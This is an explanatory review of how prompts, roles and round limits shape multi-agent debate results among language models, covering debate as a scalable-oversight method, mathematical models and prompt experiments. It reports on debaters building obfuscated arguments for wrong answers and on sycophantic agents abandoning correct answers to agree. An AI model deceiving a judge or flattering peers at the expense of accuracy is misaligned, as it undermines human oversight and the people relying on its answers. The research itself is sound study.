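# How prompts and round limits affect the results of multi-agent debate

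## What has to be fixed before a debate can start

In multi-agent debate, two or more language models exchange arguments about a question, and then a vote or a judge settles the answer. The debaters, also called agents, may be copies of one model or different models. They speak in rounds, with each debater speaking once per round. Before the debate starts, whoever runs it has to write the prompts, assign the roles and set the length. These decisions together form the protocol. (Some authors use that word only for the order and timing of turns.) Any accuracy figure from a debate therefore reflects both the models and the protocol.

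Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that a typical debate setup involves about a dozen interacting design decisions. They consider comparisons between studies unreliable when authors leave those decisions implicit, and they found that authors often only partly describe their prompts and roles.

### Three uses of debate

In a round-table debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own to reach a more accurate answer. The format goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which ran it with three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. On 100 grade-school maths problems, a single copy got 77% right and the debate got 85%.

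Judged debate is older and has a different purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to check, a problem now known as scalable oversight. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Under idealised assumptions, the range of questions the judge can settle grows with the number of statements. The game was meant for training, after which the agent can simply give its opening answer. Most later experiments run the debate itself and measure how often the judge, human or model, reaches the right answer.

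In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) ran a tournament in which nine models debated in pairs on 25 open-ended topics with no right answer, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. GPT-4 was the judge. They wanted to rank the models without crowdsourced human votes or fixed test questions, which can leak into training data. They count four rounds per debate, but they describe one model opening in the first round and the other replying in the next, so each model would get only two turns.

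### One question, three agents, two rounds

In the conference version of their paper, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate the round-table procedure in its simplest form with the sum 3 + 7×9 + 19 − 21×18, which equals −293.

Each of the three agents first gets only the question and an instruction to state the answer at the end of the response. They answer 378, −351 and −357, which are all wrong (378 is the last product, 21×18). Each agent then gets a second prompt containing the other two agents' replies, labeled as opinions from other agents. In Du and colleagues' wording for arithmetic, the prompt continues: "Use these opinions carefully as additional advice, can you provide an updated answer?" The new answers are −293, −293 and 19, so −293 wins the vote two to one.

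The illustration omits the agents' reasoning, so it does not show how two of them found the error. It is also a favourable case, and Du and colleagues include other examples where the agents settle on a wrong answer.

They call this a two-round debate, counting the independent first answers as a round. The code that Du and colleagues released counts the same way. With three agents and two rounds, each agent answers once and revises once, for six model calls in all. A reader who took "two rounds of debate" to mean two revisions would make nine calls instead.

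The outcome here depends on the round limit. If the debate had stopped after the first answers, the vote would have been a three-way tie. The released code breaks ties by choosing the first answer in the list, so the result would have been 378.

### The choices in a protocol

The sum example already required most of the decisions in a debate protocol: how to word the prompts, which roles to assign, what order the agents speak in, what each agent sees, how many rounds to allow, how to choose the answer, and how to handle ties and unreadable replies.

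The wording to fix includes at least the opening prompt and the revision prompt, and in a judged debate also the judge's instructions. Du and colleagues used two revision prompts to control how quickly the agents came to agree. One asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", and the other offered those opinions "as additional advice". For judges, Irving and colleagues suggested the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge prompt of Moniri and colleagues lists factuality alongside clarity, persuasiveness and conciseness, so a judge could vote for a less truthful debater while following it.

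In 53.6% of the 151 debate setups that Motger and colleagues extracted from their studies, the agents' roles consisted of nothing more than the task prompt. In other setups, designers give the agents an expertise or a temperament, or assign each a side to defend. Assigning sides guarantees disagreement, even on questions where every agent would have given the same answer on its own.

Agents can speak one after another or all at once. Motger and colleagues found that the two arrangements were about equally common, at 42.4% and 47.0% of setups. When agents speak in sequence, the early speakers can anchor the later ones, yet few studies vary the order and measure its effect. Order can also affect judges. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind warns that language models respond to features as irrelevant as which debater had the last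 word. Moniri and colleagues guard against this by running every topic twice with the sides swapped.

Agents can respond only to what they see, so the setup has to specify what each agent and the judge can read. In most setups, every agent reads every other agent's full text. About a tenth pass on summaries instead, which use fewer tokens but can omit the detail that would have exposed a mistake. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judges had no access to the story under debate, whereas judges in earlier experiments could see it for a short time. A judge who has read part of the story depends less on the debaters.

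Nearly all the systems that Tillmann (2025) examined in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* stop after a fixed number of rounds. The alternative is a stopping rule, which ends the debate based on what the agents have said, for instance once they all agree. Irving and colleagues give an example of how a fixed limit can change the result. Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four. They solve this with a stopping rule under which the debate continues until one agent resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

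The round limit can also change how much debate appears to help. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the agents chose them. With four pixels, it was 48.2% and 85.2%. The judge was more accurate after the longer debate, but debate improved its accuracy more with four pixels (37.0 points) than with six (29.5 points).

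A debate needs a method for turning the discussion into an answer. Tillmann finds three common ones: a majority vote, a judge, or consensus, which he defines as no agent objecting to the proposed answer. Consensus can deadlock if the designer has not provided a fallback. A judge does not have to name a winner. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked its human judges for probabilities, so that a judge confused by the debate could report low confidence instead of guessing.

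A debate needs rules for ties and unreadable replies, but published descriptions seldom say much about them. The code from Du and colleagues, which they call preliminary, treats unreadable replies in three ways. The arithmetic script drops them and lets the remaining agents vote. The script for multiple-choice questions can mark the whole question wrong. The script for grade-school maths counts a question as correct if replies containing no number win the vote. Such cases are probably rare, but they will be more common for models that ignore formatting instructions. Moniri and colleagues' rule for ties has a larger effect. A model wins a topic only if it wins both debates on it, so many topics end as draws.

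### What debate has to beat

A score for debate means little without a comparison, which also has to be chosen. For round-table debate, the natural comparison is self-consistency, which takes the most frequent of several independent answers from one model. A round-table debate usually ends in a vote, and the vote alone may account for part of the gain. On the grade-school maths problems, debate scored eight points higher than a single agent, but Du and colleagues got half of that gain from a vote without debate, which scored 81%. The other half is four problems out of 100, and each score has a standard error of nearly four points.

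Self-consistency also needs as much compute as the debate for a fair comparison. A vote among three answers takes three model calls, while three agents debating for two rounds make six. A compute-matched baseline is a method without debate that gets as many calls or tokens as the debate used. Matching calls here means voting among six independent answers instead of three. Matching tokens would allow even more answers, because each revision prompt includes the other agents' replies, which the model has to process again.

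The strength of the baseline can matter as much as anything in the debate. On arithmetic, majority voting scored 69.0% in the 2023 version of Du and colleagues' paper and 75.0% in the version published in 2024. Debate scored 81.8% in both, so its advantage over voting fell from 12.8 points to 6.8.

Judged debate needs a different comparison, because a judge who hears any argument may learn something from it. One such comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. If there are two possible answers and the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong one half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. If judges do better after a debate than after consultancy, the opponent has presumably contributed something. The difference in length can also affect the result, since the judge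 hears eight speeches in four rounds of debate but only four in four rounds of consultancy. The experimenter has to equalise either the number of rounds or the amount of text.

### Shift, compression and reversal

If changing one element of a protocol moves the scores, how much this matters depends on whether the models' scores move together. The scores below are invented. Each column shows a different protocol applied to the same two models and questions.

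| Invented scores, % correct | Original protocol | Uniform shift | Compression | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 | 73 | 68 |
| Model B | 70 | 64 | 71 | 75 |
| A's lead over B | +10 | +10 | +2 | −7 |

If a change in the debate protocol raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. But the change can still reverse a conclusion about whether debate outperforms another method. For example, if model A scores 77 with self-consistency, which uses none of the debate prompts, then lowering its debate score from 80 to 74 puts debate three points behind self-consistency instead of three points ahead.

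Under compression, A stays ahead, but by less. The models are the same in every column, so the protocol must have narrowed the gap. A reader who saw only the compressed scores would conclude that the two models were nearly equal, and might even doubt which was ahead, because on a test of 100 questions a score near 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, more than twice the remaining lead. In a reversal, B comes out ahead, so which model looks better depends on the protocol.

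Compression and reversal are both interactions, in the statistical sense that the effect of one choice depends on another. In the last column, the new protocol lowers A's score by twelve points and raises B's by five. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal reasoning, found a real interaction. Models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better when the agents had to reach consensus, while models of around 8 billion did significantly better with a vote, apparently because the smaller ones too readily accepted whichever line of reasoning came first or dominated. The choice of rule therefore changes the size of the gap between large and small models, though this finding alone does not reverse their ranking, since the large ones could lead under both rules.

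Moniri and colleagues saw one pairing reverse when the judge changed. Over 25 topics, Llama-2-13b lost to Mixtral 0–5 with 20 draws when GPT-4 was the judge, but won 8–4 with 13 draws when Llama-3-70b was the judge. Both results depended on a small number of decided topics. Llama-2-13b's pairings with the other seven models had the same winner under both judges.

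## What mathematical models predict about wording and length

The earliest mathematical result about debate concerns its length. Irving and colleagues worked out which questions a limited judge could settle if two perfect debaters argued in front of it. Later theorists modelled round-table debate to study whether agents who read each other's answers move towards the right one. None of these models has a variable for the wording of a prompt, but several include the weight an agent gives to its peers, which a prompt could plausibly change.

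### Longer debates and harder questions

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debate, the program can answer only the questions it can solve directly, a class known as P. If one agent may make a single statement, the program can also settle questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are quick to check. A reply from a second agent extends the program's reach again, and each further statement extends it by one more level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal debaters can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe that each level is larger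 than the one below, but nobody has proved it. A round in this result is a single statement, so n rounds give each debater about n/2 turns.

A round limit that is long enough for one question can be too short for a larger one, as Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes shows. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^20, which is about a million, and the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is false but the halves add up to it, at least one of the halves must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits they disagree about one number, which the judge can test. If the round limit stops them after 10 splits, they still disagree about a block of 1,024 numbers, and the judge cannot tell who is right.

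The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies its rule without error. The theorist can also choose a judge to suit the problem. In an experiment, the judge's instructions are part of its rule. If they reward something other than the right answer, such as persuasiveness, the theorem no longer applies, even with extra rounds. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

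Real debaters fall short of optimal play. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A debater defending a wrong answer can build a long, complicated chain of argument that the honest debater cannot rebut simply. More rounds may give that debater more room to do this. The theorem shows the best that a longer debate could achieve, and does not predict that accuracy will rise with each round.

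### Counting other agents' answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reached a much less favourable result for round-table debate. They represent an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer, as if the agent had already seen that many votes for it. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution defined by the counts, then draws an answer using those probabilities. The overall probability of each answer is therefore its share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has read.

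Take an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads one answer from a peer that is right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the agent's belief rises to 4/6, and if the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

which is where the agent started. The same holds for any number of answers. An agent with S counts, a share p of them right, who reads m answers that are each right with probability p, ends with an expected belief of (pS + pm)/(S + m), which is again p.

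Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but stays the same on average. The optional stopping theorem implies that ending the debate early, based on what has happened so far, does not change the expected belief.

The result requires that the agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. Identical agents who all read each other meet this condition, but restricting whose answers each agent reads can break it. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle agent reads both neighbours but the outer two read only the middle one. After one round, the middle agent can hold a belief of 0.40 while the average of the three is 0.38.

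Choi and colleagues' theorem concerns the average agent rather than the group's vote. The table applies their model to five identical agents that start with counts of 3 and 2 and read all five answers in each revision.

| | Average agent right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 60.0% | 68.3% |
| After one revision | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| After two revisions | 60.0% | 66.2% |
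| After one revision, each answer counted five times | 60.0% | 64.6% |

Voting helps because independent errors tend to cancel out. Once the agents have read the same answers, they tend to be wrong together, and the vote corrects fewer of their errors. In this model, a longer debate does not make the average agent more accurate and slightly lowers the group's accuracy.

The last row shows what would happen if a prompt made agents trust every answer more. Each answer would add several counts instead of one. The agents would agree sooner and the vote would lose more of its advantage, but the average agent would be right just as often. If this model is right, the two revision prompts that Du and colleagues used to control the speed of agreement should not change the average agent's accuracy.

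### How well the prediction holds

Choi and colleagues tested the model with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama3.1-8B, both small open language models. They tracked the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds on seven benchmarks and described the curves as "essentially flat". For Qwen, accuracy on four benchmarks changed by about a point or less between the first round and the fifth. On arithmetic and on grade-school maths it fell by between four and five points. "Flat" is a poor description of the formal logic results, where accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, though chance could explain part of that drop because the set has 126 questions.

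The curves also appear to leave out the first revision, since the series begins at round one and Choi and colleagues do not count the independent first answers as a round. Qwen agents answering alone got 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on grade-school maths, but the series starts at 54.0% and 77.4%. If the figures are comparable, the largest change was a drop in accuracy when the agents first read each other's answers, and the model does not predict it.

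Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing the agents' accuracy before a round with their average accuracy over five reruns of that round. The two differed by at most 2.3 points in six comparisons on formal logic. Each agent in this test read only some of the other agents' responses, and according to the researchers' own analysis, the theorem does not guarantee a constant expected belief under that protocol. They suggest that expected belief still stays close to constant in short debates.

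In Choi and colleagues' comparison, whether debate or voting scored higher depended on the formatting instruction and the code that read the replies. They told the agents to put the final answer in curly brackets in a fixed form. On grade-school maths, Qwen then scored 94.0% with a vote on the first answers and 88.7% after two rounds of debate. When they extracted answers with the method from Du and colleagues instead, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%.

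### Giving right answers more weight

Expected belief stays constant in this model because right and wrong answers have the same pull. Suppose that the agent with counts of 3 and 2 adds two counts for a right answer and still only one for a wrong answer. Its expected belief becomes

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63.

Repeating this every round steadily raises the belief, so a longer debate now helps. If wrong answers get double weight instead, the expected belief falls to 0.57 and a longer debate hurts.

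An agent does not know which answers are right, so it needs another signal. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use confidence. Each agent rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and their model gives each answer a weight between 0 and 1 in proportion to that rating. They argue that expected belief rises if right answers have higher average confidence than wrong ones.

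The proof assumes that the total confidence in a round is unrelated to the share of it on right answers, which is only approximately true. For example, in 51% of cases right answers might have a weight of 1, and in the rest almost none, while wrong answers always have a weight of 0.5. Right answers then have slightly more weight on average, but the expected belief of the agent in the example still falls from 0.600 to 0.599. The conclusion is safer when confidence clearly separates right answers from wrong ones.

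Untrained models barely meet that condition. On a set of hard questions, Qwen's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 58% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to raise this to 75% and to use other agents' confidence. With five agents and five rounds, counting the first answers as a round, ordinary debate scored 84.7% on grade-school maths, a vote 90.8%, and debate with the trained model 91.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding scores were 33.9%, 33.5% and 35.0%.

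These gains over voting are small and may not come entirely from confidence, since the training also rewarded right answers. A Llama model that started from a more varied set of answers but was trained without the confidence reward scored 89.1% on grade-school maths, against 88.2% for the version with confidence alone. Prompting untrained agents to state their confidence should help less, and overconfident agents could make the debate worse.

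Agents can also judge the arguments for themselves. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for this private critique to Choi and colleagues' model, and belief in the correct answer drifts upwards if the critique tends to favour the truth. Agents must have done something like this in Du and colleagues' sum, where two agents found the right total after three wrong first answers. An agent that only counted answers would have become less likely to find it. Real agents can work through the problem again, and a revision prompt may encourage or discourage this.

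### Similar models and the majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model an agent's use of its peers' answers differently. In their model, an agent reading a question infers an underlying idea, called a latent concept, and answers according to it. For a factual question about a film, the concept might be the scene it asks about. The agent treats each peer's answer as evidence about which concept is right and multiplies these pieces of evidence together.

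A majority sways an agent much more if the agent multiplies odds than if it counts answers. Suppose an agent initially considers the right concept twice as likely as a wrong one, and each answer it reads doubles the odds of the concept behind it. If three of ten answers are right and seven are wrong, the odds of the right concept become 2 × 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 8. With twenty answers split in the same proportion, they fall to 1 to 128. An agent that started with counts of 3 for the right concept and 2 for the wrong one, and added the ten answers to them, would still hold a belief of 0.4 in the right concept.

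Estornell and Liu prove three results about multi-agent debate. As the number of identical agents grows, the probability that another round changes the concept they consider most likely goes to zero. As the number of similar answers grows, those answers outweigh both the other answers and the question. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. The first two results concern very large groups, while most debates use only a few agents. These results don't establish how many rounds a group of three or five needs to settle, but further rounds only repeat the leading concept once it has stopped changing.

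Unlike Choi and colleagues' model, this one predicts that a prompt encouraging agreement should help where most first answers are right and hurt where most are wrong. If the prompt raises trust so that each answer quadruples the odds, the agent's odds on the right concept end at one to 128 after the ten answers, instead of one to eight. If seven of the ten had been right, the same prompt would have strengthened the right answer just as much. The prompt's effect would therefore depend on the language model's starting accuracy, and the prompt could widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one on the same questions.

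### When debate should beat a vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) also treat answers as evidence about a latent concept, but their conclusion is more favourable to debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions Hu and colleagues set. At least one agent has to start with an answer that fits the true concept better than any other, which Hu and colleagues call a correct seed. Once the concept is known, the agents' answers also have to be independent of the question and the earlier discussion. Under these and some further technical conditions, debate is more likely to end with the right answer than a vote on the first answers.

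Yoa and colleagues reconcile this with the martingale result by arguing that debate is neutral when agents are alike and all read each other, but can correct errors when a correct seed is present. This cannot be the whole explanation, because correct seeds are common in the neutral case too. Among five agents that each have a belief of 0.6 in the right answer, at least one gives that answer in 99% of debates, yet the expected belief does not change. The right answer also has to be more convincing than the wrong ones. In the example with three right answers out of ten, suppose that each right answer multiplies the odds of the right concept by ten, because its reasoning holds up, while each wrong answer still only halves them. The odds are then 2 × 10³/2⁷, or about 16 to one in favour of the right concept, even though most of the answers are wrong.

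Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and started the debate from the five most varied, so that more debates would begin with at least one right answer. For Qwen, the share of questions where this happened rose from 79% to 91%. Their proof that the method helps assumes that a more varied starting pool never lowers the chance of success. But if agents only count how many others gave each answer, a more varied pool can lower that chance, because some of the discarded duplicates will be right.

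Real agents' ability to recognise a better argument seems to depend on the model. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested agents on logic problems. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used. When the majority was wrong, the models differed clearly in how often they recovered, and the weaker ones were less able to judge the quality of others' reasoning. The same number of rounds could therefore correct one model's errors but entrench another's.

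This also makes it risky to end a debate when the agents agree. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes agents converging on a wrong answer while appearing highly confident, and proposes returning a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That guarantee holds at a round fixed in advance, but not necessarily if the debate stops whenever the agents agree.

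## Experiments that change the wording

The mathematical models give conflicting predictions about whether a prompt that makes agents trust each other more would change their accuracy. In experiments, researchers have told agents how often to agree, how agreeable to be, what tone to take and what to check. The wording can change how much agents say they agree without changing their final answers, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

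### Telling agents to agree or disagree

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared three debate protocols with several non-debate methods on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

One of the protocols, Multi-Persona, has two debaters, an "angel" and a "devil", and a judge who can end the debate early. The angel answers first. Whatever the angel answers, the devil's standard prompt begins "You disagree with my answer. Provide your answer and reasons", so when the angel is right, the devil has to argue for a wrong answer. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 US medical licensing exam questions, Multi-Persona's best configuration scored 58%, compared with 60% for a single agent and 65% for Medprompt, which combines several independent answers from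 a model that has seen worked examples. Averaged over all the datasets, Multi-Persona's final answers were less accurate than the angel's first answers.

Smit and colleagues then added a different instruction, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varied X, which they call the agreement intensity, from 0 to 100. An agent that sees one question at a time cannot meet a quota, so the number probably works as a hint about how readily to agree. Varying it did change how often the agents agreed in the first round.

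Smit and colleagues tuned the agreement level in the prompt on 376 medical exam questions. This improved Multi-Persona by about 15% and Society of Minds, their name for the procedure of Du and colleagues, by about 5%, but hardly changed ChatEval. They concluded that a prompt cannot steer agreement equally well in every protocol. When they ran Multi-Persona at 90% agreement on all of MedQA, it went from the worst protocol to the best, ahead of Medprompt. They believed this result was a record for the model. However, they describe the 376 tuning questions as a subset of MedQA. If all of them were in the final test, they had already used about 30% of the test questions to choose the setting.

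Some of the improvement must come from removing disagreement that had lowered accuracy. At 90% agreement the devil mostly endorses the angel's answer, so the debate is not very different from asking one agent. That alone should have raised Multi-Persona to about the single-agent level of 60%. Since it also scored higher than Medprompt, the remaining disagreement may have been useful, unless the angel was already more accurate than the single agents.

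The pattern reversed on 50 arithmetic puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, where Multi-Persona did better when the devil disagreed strongly. Smit and colleagues had given each puzzle only two answer choices, so a devil who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. Both results fit Estornell and Liu's prediction that agreement helps when the first answers tend to be right, although 50 puzzles is a small sample. The results do not refute the martingale model, because it describes identical agents, and here one agent was told to disagree.

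In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, which in a debate means agreeing for the sake of harmony at the expense of the task. They used newer models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, and varied agreement with eight personas instead of a percentage. The prompt for the most agreeable persona, the "peacemaker", describes the agent as a sycophant and tells it to "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear". The prompt for the least agreeable, the "troublemaker", tells the agent to put accuracy and honesty first even if that means disagreeing, but does not tell it to attack. The scale therefore changes both how willing the agent is to agree and how much importance it is told to place on being right.

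Yao and colleagues ran round-table debates of five rounds, numbering the independent first answers as round 0, and tried every combination of personas. Their results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were as follows.

| Debaters | No persona | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

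The worst combination of personas lowered each pair's score by about two points, while the best raised it by one point or less. The mixed pair's gain came from the best of 81 combinations tested on the same 1,200 or so questions, and a search that large could easily produce a one-point gain by chance. No choice of personas raised either pair above the 85.5% that a single Qwen agent scored. Personas mattered more on MMLU Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, where the best and worst combinations for Qwen and Llama were up to 5.9 points apart.

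Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, but the evidence for this is uneven. In three-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, the best combination was a peacemaker with troublemakers, but the best mixed pair in the table consisted of two troublemakers. Two peacemakers gave the lowest score for the Qwen pair. Changing the judge's persona instead of the debaters' made little difference to accuracy.

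ConsensAgent (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) automatically revises the agents' prompts to reduce sycophancy. Yao and colleagues object that this treats sycophancy as purely harmful, when some deference also lets an agent adopt a peer's correct answer. Automatic revision also makes it harder to tell which wording produced a result, because the prompts can differ between debates. If ConsensAgent uses extra model calls to revise prompts, a compute-matched baseline should be given the same extra compute.

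### Settings chosen on other questions

If researchers try many settings on a test and report the best score, that score exaggerates how well the method would do on new questions. On the 50 arithmetic puzzles, for example, Society of Minds scored 56% with its best configuration and 46% with its median one. A score near 50% on so few questions has a standard error of about seven points, so the best configuration may have scored higher only by chance.

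Smit and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing the settings on some datasets and scoring them on another. They used three medical and three non-medical datasets. To score a method on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, they applied the configuration with the highest average accuracy on the other two medical datasets, unchanged. They repeated this for every method and dataset. The configurations differed in the number of agents and rounds as well as the prompts, so the test covers the whole protocol, not only the wording.

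On the medical questions, every method except Multi-Persona beat the average single agent, and the two best methods, self-consistency and Medprompt, use no debate. On the non-medical questions, the single agents beat every method except Multi-Persona and self-consistency. Multi-Persona was an exception in both groups, presumably because its devil agent was still prompted to disagree, which hurt it on the medical questions but may have helped on the puzzles, where disagreement was useful.

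The agreement instruction came after this test, and Smit and colleagues do not report testing it the same way. A setting chosen on either MedQA or PubMedQA would probably have worked on the other, since both favoured high agreement, but it would have been a poor choice for the puzzles.

Smit and colleagues also tested the agreement level that worked best for Multi-Persona with GPT-3.5 on other models, using MedQA. It worked well with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from another developer. They suggest that differences in architecture might be responsible, but leave the question open. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also come from the same company, which may have trained them to follow instructions in similar ways.

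Yao and colleagues do not describe a comparable check. They searched for the best and worst personas on the same questions they used for the reported scores, so their ranges show how far personas could move accuracy on those questions, but not how much a user would gain by copying the best combination.

Smit and colleagues found that the accuracy of the baselines, a single agent and self-consistency, also varied widely with the prompt. A researcher who tunes only the debate prompts could therefore mistake the benefit of tuning for a benefit of debate.

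### Telling agents to be right

Telling agents that only correctness counts might stop them from abandoning right answers in order to agree. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tried this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* after a standard prompt had given poor results. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with copies of one model and some mixed. The agents answered independently and then revised their answers twice, which Wynn and colleagues call two rounds. On CommonsenseQA, all ten groups were 0.8 to 8 points less accurate after the debate than a vote on their first answers. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

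In the new prompts, Wynn and colleagues told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. They took the idea from political surveys, in which respondents showed less partisan bias on factual questions when they could earn money for right answers. The change did not significantly reduce how often agents abandoned right answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

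The comparison with surveys is loose, because the respondents could earn real money and the models only read a sentence about a payoff. Wynn and colleagues also report no final accuracy for this prompt, so accuracy may have stayed the same or even improved if the agents also corrected more wrong answers. The experiment does show that the prompt failed to stop the switches it was meant to prevent.

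The troublemaker persona similarly tells agents to value accuracy over agreement. Giving it to both agents produced the best result for Qwen and Llama on CommonsenseQA, but this was only about one point higher than using no persona.

A more specific instruction is to check the other agents' work. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two revision prompts on the small open models Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. The standard prompt told the agent to compare the other solutions with its own and revise its answer if needed. The verification prompt told it to verify its previous answer against the others and write a short note on the most important agreement or disagreement before answering.

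In one test, Zhao and colleagues selected questions that at least one agent had first answered correctly and at least one had answered incorrectly. They then gave one agent either three short messages from peers supporting the right answer or neutral messages with no evidence for any answer. Each percentage below comes from 50 questions from either GPQA or MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

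| Model and questions | Standard, neutral messages | Verify, neutral messages | Standard, right answer supported | Verify, right answer supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 32% | 32% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Redux | 28% | 38% | 58% | 42% |
| OLMo3-7B, GPQA | 30% | 30% | 80% | 86% |
| OLMo3-7B, MMLU-Redux | 30% | 30% | 80% | 88% |

Both models did better when peers supported the right answer, but Qwen used that support better with the standard prompt and OLMo with the verification prompt. Across the two sets of questions combined, Qwen scored 54% with the standard prompt and 44% with the verification prompt, while OLMo scored 80% and 87%. Averaged over both models, the two prompts scored almost the same, at 67% and 65.5%. The prompt's effect differed by 17 points between the models, with a standard error of roughly nine points if the answers are independent. This suggests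 that the prompt's effect depends on the model, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish that.

These scores cover only cases in which the peers are right, so a prompt that makes an agent more sceptical would score badly here but might do better when the peers are wrong. In a separate test of the response to wrong arguments, Zhao and colleagues took right and wrong explanations of matched length, removed the stated answers, and measured how each explanation changed the model's preference for the right answer. For Qwen on GPQA, the difference between the effects of right and wrong explanations, measured as a change in log-odds, rose from 1.90 with the standard prompt to 4.59 with the verification prompt, though the margins of error overlap. The two prompts gave similar results in the other three comparisons. Qwen may therefore have become better at distinguishing good reasoning from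 bad on GPQA, even though it was no more accurate when peers simply backed the right answer.

Besides the instruction to verify, the two prompts differed in how much they asked the agent to write. One required a note before the answer, and the other told the agent to return only its final solution. The extra writing may have helped OLMo or hindered Qwen, regardless of any effect from verification.

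### Changing the tone without changing the answer

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) measured what agents said about each other's arguments separately from the answers they held. Two or three agents debated each of 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The agents were drawn from GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines. The prompt for each reply came in one of three versions. The friendly version told the agent to seek common ground and concede where the other agent had a point. The hostile version told it to stress-test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. The neutral version added no such instruction. The agent then wrote its reply, rated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and stated its current answer to the survey question.

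The tone of the instructions had a large effect on reported agreement. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, 65% to 92% under neutral ones, and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. These models therefore mostly agreed with each other by default. A separate model rated the replies without seeing the agents' ratings or instructions, and it gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases, so the tone changed what the agents wrote as well as the ratings they chose.

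The choice of models influenced what replaced strong agreement. When two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra debated under hostile instructions, 71% of replies expressed qualified agreement and 12% qualified disagreement. In pairs of models from different developers, 44% of replies expressed qualified disagreement. An observer judging the debates by tone would conclude that the mixed pairs had much more to disagree about.

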